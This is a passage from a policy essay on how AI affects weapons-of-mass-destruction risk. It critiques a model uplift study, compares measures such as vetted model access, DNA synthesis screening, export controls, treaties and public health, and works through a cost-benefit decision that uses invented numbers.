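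The last error is to let one weapon type stand for all of them. A document with "WMD" or "CBRN" in its title makes this error if all its evidence is about viruses. People dispute how much priority biology deserves, but even someone who would put it first can't use a virology result to assess a nerve agent. Hersman and Nelson stress that the technical steps for making sarin are entirely different from those for making a virus, and complain that some companies publish tests on pandemics but give no details on chemical or improvised explosive attacks. They add that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI today may be rehearsing for a biological one. They offer no case of this, so it is better treated as a possibility to check than as a known pattern.

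### Questions narrow enough to answer

A sceptic could say this overstates the difficulty, because most officials don't need to know the total effect of AI on WMD. They need to know whether to restrict a model or refuse a licence, and researchers can often answer questions that narrow. Similarly, a navy could test whether electrically fired guns hit more targets without having a single figure for the effect of electricity on war.

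Beam's developer wanted to know whether releasing the model would add to the biological risk from models already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a test of whether an early version of Beam gave novices more help than the open-weight Kimi K3 in planning how to reconstruct one dangerous virus. The 20 participants didn't know which model they were using, and they did no lab work. The test question is well stated because it specifies the actor, task and baseline, and a company can answer it before a release.

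The report also acknowledges that one participant's work could noticeably change a group's average, and that the result might not apply to other pathogens. But it then cites the small sample and one extreme result as grounds for concluding that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". Those are reasons for a weaker conclusion, and a comparison between two models can't by itself show that neither helps.

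A test with 20 people can establish little. Suppose ten used each model, and graders approved five plans from one group and two from the other. The gap is 30 percentage points, but the usual 95% interval runs from about −10 to +70, so the result would be compatible with no difference or a huge one. The developer answered a broader question than the one it had asked, which is an easy mistake to make when people want the broader answer.

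The sceptic's argument holds well for decisions about one model, one kind of user and one task, as long as the study is large enough and someone repeats it when the models change. It holds less well where the law or secrecy prevents the test, as with most questions about state programmes. It also fails for uses nobody has thought of, just as measuring how much water a steam engine pumped out of a mine would not have helped an eighteenth-century engineer foresee the railway.

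Narrow answers also do not add up to an overall answer by themselves. A licensing officer deciding on one shipment does not need one, but a finance ministry dividing a budget between vaccines, chemical inspections and the protection of nuclear sites has to compare the threats. For that it will need rough ranges and someone's judgement about the parts that nobody has tested.

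## Choosing a response and a date for review

Officials can sometimes choose a measure without settling how much AI adds to the danger. A rule that requires DNA manufacturers to screen orders applies equally to people who planned an attack with textbooks and people who used a chatbot. Limits on a chatbot, however, affect only its users, and they achieve little if the chatbot was never much help.

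Several entries in the use-case record can help narrow the choice of measures. If the tool is a model on a company's website, the company can restrict it. If the actor still lacks data, the owners of those data can guard them. A remaining barrier, such as the difficulty of obtaining a dangerous strain, is worth reinforcing, and any visible trace is worth watching for. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) similarly arranges proposed measures for biology by the steps an attacker would take.

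| Measure | Use-cases it reaches | Use-cases it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards and vetted access | People who use a company's hosted model, especially novices | Open-weight models, a state's own models, approved users with hidden aims | Refused or delayed research |
| Testing before release and incident reporting | New models from large developers | Models nobody tests, and any case where nobody acts on the result | Slower releases |
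| Export controls on models, equipment or data | Foreign buyers who need a listed item or a private dataset | Published models and data, and anything the actor can make at home | Lost trade and scientific exchange |
| Controls on materials and synthesis orders | Anyone who has to buy a controlled item, with or without AI | Existing stocks, theft, suppliers that do not check | Checks on many innocent customers |
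| Inspection and verification | State programmes at sites inspectors can visit | Small groups, hidden sites and most biological work | Staff, and states' consent |
| Public health and response | Any biological attack, and some chemical ones | Nuclear weapons, and harm before anyone notices | Spending every year, attack or not |

### Model safeguards and vetted access

Refusals and classifiers apply to every user of a hosted model, which runs on computers the developer controls. Under vetted access, the developer also reserves some abilities for users whose identity, employer and purpose it has checked. Anthropic's Mythos and Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo are examples of vetted access. A company can impose such limits in a day, and vetting lets it give a vaccine researcher help that it refuses to other users.

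Vetting works best against novices, who usually have no laboratory or employer to name. It is much less effective against a state programme, whose scientists have real degrees and may not know what their work is for.

A company's restrictions on its closed model don't apply to open-weight models, so they delay misuse only until an open-weight model catches up, probably within months. The delay is useful only if a government uses it to act, for example by introducing rules for DNA suppliers.

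Limits on data could last longer. In August 2026 RAND recommended nine overlapping measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to Axios. Steph Guerra, who led the work, said drug companies already keep much of their data private, and open tools and data from universities are the greater concern. She wants "tiered systems of access", so that mainly legitimate scientists can get the datasets most vulnerable to misuse. Developers can't train an open-weight model on data they can't get. But nobody can recall data that people have downloaded, and biology advances partly because scientists share their results. A government should therefore restrict only a few datasets, and only after somebody has shown how each could help with a weapon.

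### Testing, incident reports and the law

Bajema and Zarka want governments to support research that establishes what many different models can do on WMD-relevant tasks, and then to test those models often. The value of a test depends on what officials will do about a bad result. If the model is open-weight, they have to act before it is released.

Model safeguards in the United States are still mostly voluntary, according to the Belfer Center, but some states now regulate how developers manage the risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the risk that a leading model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks, and critical safety incidents must be reported within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.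 According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

These laws are unlikely to reveal much suspected weapons work. Under SB 53, harm from a catastrophic risk counts as an incident, but a suspicious project that a company stops before anyone is hurt generally doesn't. Anthropic's five biology cases probably would not have qualified. Both laws also focus on large general-purpose models, so they do little about a specialised biological design tool that a university puts online.

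The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble lists lower barriers to CBRN weapons among them. These developers must also report serious incidents. In July 2026, the EU delayed separate duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act exempts AI that is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it wouldn't cover a model that a state built for its own weapons programme.

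### Controls on goods, orders and exports

Controls on materials work whichever tool the actor used. For nuclear weapons they are the obvious priority.

In biology, the closest equivalent is synthesis screening, in which DNA manufacturers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. The Belfer Center points out that US screening doesn't bind all private suppliers, so a buyer refused by one company can try another. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also warns that a fixed list would not be enough if people could easily design new organisms, though it describes this as considerably beyond the AI systems of its time. Closing the gaps between suppliers therefore seems more urgent than preparing for entirely new organisms, although a government could do both.

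Export controls are stronger for equipment than for models, because a machine has to cross a border. A government can stop a company from sending a closed model's parameters abroad, but it can't restrict the export of a file that anyone can download. Private data are easier to control than published data for the same reason.

Bajema and Zarka recommend updating export controls and IAEA safeguards to counter AI-assisted evasion, and developing software to detect suspicious purchasing patterns. Under this approach, controls would still apply to goods, and AI would help find suspicious buyers. This looks more practical than adding general-purpose models to a control list, because licensing officers already know which goods matter.

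Some writers oppose limits on AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that AI could make a state much more powerful, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. A government that limited its own AI while a rival cheated could lose a great deal, and the cheating would be hard to detect. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) favours restraint, but cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why states struggle to limit a technology when its military and civilian uses look alike and both are widespread. These are good arguments against a treaty that caps general-purpose models, but weak ones against customs checks or DNA screening, which don't limit any country's AI.

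### Inspection and the treaty forums

Inspectors can reach state programmes that company safeguards miss, if the state lets them in. The OPCW group recommends software to digitise member states' declarations about their chemical activities, so that staff could search them and look for inconsistencies. People would still review the results. The OPCW would need to hire data scientists and software engineers, and member states would have to pay for them.

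The treaties are adapting slowly. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*. Shaw and colleagues note that negotiators also removed all language on AI from the draft.

The deleted passage concerned AI in nuclear command and control, not AI helping a new state to build a bomb, so losing it was a smaller setback for nonproliferation than it sounds. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the passage in earlier drafts. The conference failed for reasons other than AI. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* describes a dispute over wording about Iran as a very important reason.

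Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are preparing for a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that their working group had only five negotiating days left after its August 2026 meeting. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing science and technology, which could give them a regular place to discuss AI. In December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the group that the convention still had no permanent scientific body, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Such a body would help members understand new tools, but it wouldn't detect secret laboratories.

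Members also have to decide which threats to cover. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that measures must deal with threats to agriculture and materiel as well as AI-enabled risks. A plan that considers only an AI-designed human pandemic would be too narrow.

### Public health and response

Disease surveillance, vaccines and hospital capacity help protect against a biological attack no matter who the attacker is or what software they used. In *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense made AI a priority in its plan for US biodefence. The Commission recommends investing in AI-enabled surveillance and medical countermeasures, and in microbial forensics, which investigators use to trace where an agent came from.

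Preparation might also discourage an attack, because an attacker has less reason to use an agent if vaccines or antidotes will prevent most of the harm. Wilton Park's *The Good, the Bad, and the Actionable* (2025) calls this "deterrence by denial." The argument is stronger for a state that wants a military result than for somebody who would be satisfied with panic. Public health can't undo the first infections, but it limits the damage from an attack that other measures failed to prevent.

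### Three sets of proposals

The Asilomar Principles came out of an April 2026 conference of more than 100 experts in California. Berke and colleagues, who formed its secretariat, adopted the text in June, so it doesn't commit the other participants or their employers. In brief, the principles are:

- AI must protect human survival.
- People must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
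- The governance of AI must support nonproliferation and strategic stability.
- Developers must help to anticipate risks and govern them.
- Anyone who uses AI for monitoring and verification must do so responsibly and ethically.
- Governance must include all parts of the world.
- AI must not enable disinformation, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

One useful point in the explanation of the fifth principle is that inspectors must protect their own AI models, because a proliferator could study a stolen copy to learn how to avoid detection. But the principles set no thresholds, deadlines or penalties, and they cover nuclear and biological security while largely omitting chemical weapons. An official can use them to check a plan for omissions, but they are little help in choosing between two measures that both satisfy them.

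Bajema and Zarka make eight recommendations. Besides regular testing, public health, and stronger safeguards and export controls, they want AI training for diplomats, networks linking government, industry and researchers, limits on AI in nuclear weapons systems, AI tools for nonproliferation work, and technical defences such as software to detect false reports about WMD. They don't rank these or estimate their costs. Training and testing mainly improve later decisions, while public health and export controls reduce the danger directly, so an official with a fixed budget has to decide how to divide it between the two.

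The Wilton Park report summarises a June 2025 workshop held with Canada. Canada was then president of the Global Partnership, a G7-led group of 31 members that works against the spread of WMD. The report recommends regular searches for new technologies that matter to proliferation, a shared framework for assessing their risks, and exercises based on realistic scenarios. It also proposes checking data and technologies before assuming that anyone is complying, a change it describes as moving from "trust but verify" to "verify then trust".

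The Wilton Park report gives more attention to small companies than most proposals do. Large AI firms employ people to think about misuse, but a start-up may not know that its product could help a weapons programme. The report suggests reaching such firms through chambers of commerce and investor networks. It also warns against using open hackathons to look for CBRN weaknesses, since the participants could create new dangers. These ideas could help with the specialised tools that the American laws mostly don't cover. However, they come from one rapporteur's account of a discussion, and taking part in it doesn't mean that the Global Partnership's members have adopted them.

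### Who should decide

AI companies can restrict a dangerous ability fastest, but they lose money when they turn customers away. Herzog and colleagues observe that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. Governments act more slowly, but they can bind every company in their territory, including reluctant ones, and voters can remove at least some governments.

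Shaw and colleagues think that states have lost some of their dominance over dual-use technology and are unlikely to regain it. Because companies and governments each know things the other doesn't, they propose a standing forum where both would meet weapons experts before a crisis. Several leading AI companies and several states have endorsed continuing the Asilomar process, and a second conference is due in April 2027. But such a forum couldn't compel an unwilling company to attend, and those that did attend would be helping to write their own rules. It would be safer to let companies impose urgent restrictions and have governments confirm, change or lift them within a set time.

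Governments also disagree, especially about access to peaceful technology. According to NTI, some states at the August meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention prioritized easier access to biological materials, equipment and expertise, while others defended their right to refuse transfers that might contribute to weapons. Developing states have particular reason to worry because, according to Wilton Park, many governments in the Global South remain on the sidelines of these discussions and may get only part of the benefit.

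Vetted access could make this worse. A company that judges applicants by their institution may turn down a good scientist at a university it has never heard of. That is unfair, and it may also weaken security, because somebody shut out of a hosted model has a reason to use an open-weight one that nobody monitors. Governments that consider the rules unfair may also put less effort into enforcing controls on materials. But wider access brings more chances of misuse, so some refusals are justified. Published criteria and a right of appeal would at least let rejected applicants challenge mistakes.

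Chemical weapons officials stressed at their 2024 AI conference in Morocco that all regions should be able to benefit from the technology, according to the OPCW (2025). The OPCW group has since recommended "twinning", in which a state with advanced AI skills trains and assists one that is starting out. Berke and colleagues say that anyone restricting dangerous capabilities should also try to reduce states' reasons for wanting them.

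### A worked decision

Suppose a ministry has to decide in December 2026 how to protect the public from novices who attempt a biological attack. It is considering whether to make DNA suppliers screen their orders and whether to make AI companies limit the most hazardous biological help to vetted users. Each measure would cost $10 million a year, including the cost to legitimate researchers. All the numbers here are invented.

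The ministry doesn't know how much current models help novices. It sees a 50% chance that AI adds no risk, in which case it expects an average of 20 deaths a year. It sees a 50% chance that AI triples the risk, which would raise the average to 60. It estimates that screening would prevent 30% of the deaths in either case. Vetted access would affect only the 40 deaths that AI might add. The ministry thinks that 20 of these would involve hosted models, and that vetting would prevent 80% of those 20.

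| Expected deaths prevented each year | If AI adds nothing | If AI triples the risk | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening alone | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Vetted access alone | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Extra benefit of vetted access once screening is in place | 0 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

Vetted access prevents fewer deaths in the last row because screening would already have prevented 30% of them.

If the ministry will spend up to $2 million to prevent one death, a $10 million measure has to prevent at least five deaths a year. Screening passes that test even if AI adds nothing to the risk, so the ministry can adopt it without waiting for another laboratory trial. Vetted access passes narrowly, with 5.6 deaths prevented a year, but that figure depends on two guesses. The measure would fail if the chance that AI triples the risk were below about 45% (5 ÷ 11.2) instead of 50%, or if hosted models were involved in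 less than about 45% of the added risk.

The ministry should write these conditions down before any new results arrive. Its decision might read:

> From January 2027, DNA suppliers must screen orders, and AI companies must limit the most hazardous biological help to vetted users. We will reconsider vetted access immediately if new evidence indicates a less than 45% chance that AI triples the risk, or if tests show that an open-weight model helps novices as much as the restricted models do. Otherwise we will review vetted access by 30 April 2027 and screening by December 2028.

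The two measures have different review dates because the reasons for them will go out of date at different speeds. The case for vetted access depends on which models people can download, and that could change within months. An April review would also roughly coincide with the second Asilomar conference. The case for screening depends mainly on whether attackers still need to order DNA and whether suppliers comply, and those conditions will probably change more slowly.

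The fixed dates matter because an event meant to trigger a review may never happen, for instance if nobody pays for the trial or tests the open-weight model. The OPCW group similarly wrote of its own work that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient". If the April review finds that open-weight models have caught up, the ministry could drop vetted access and spend the $10 million on disease surveillance instead.
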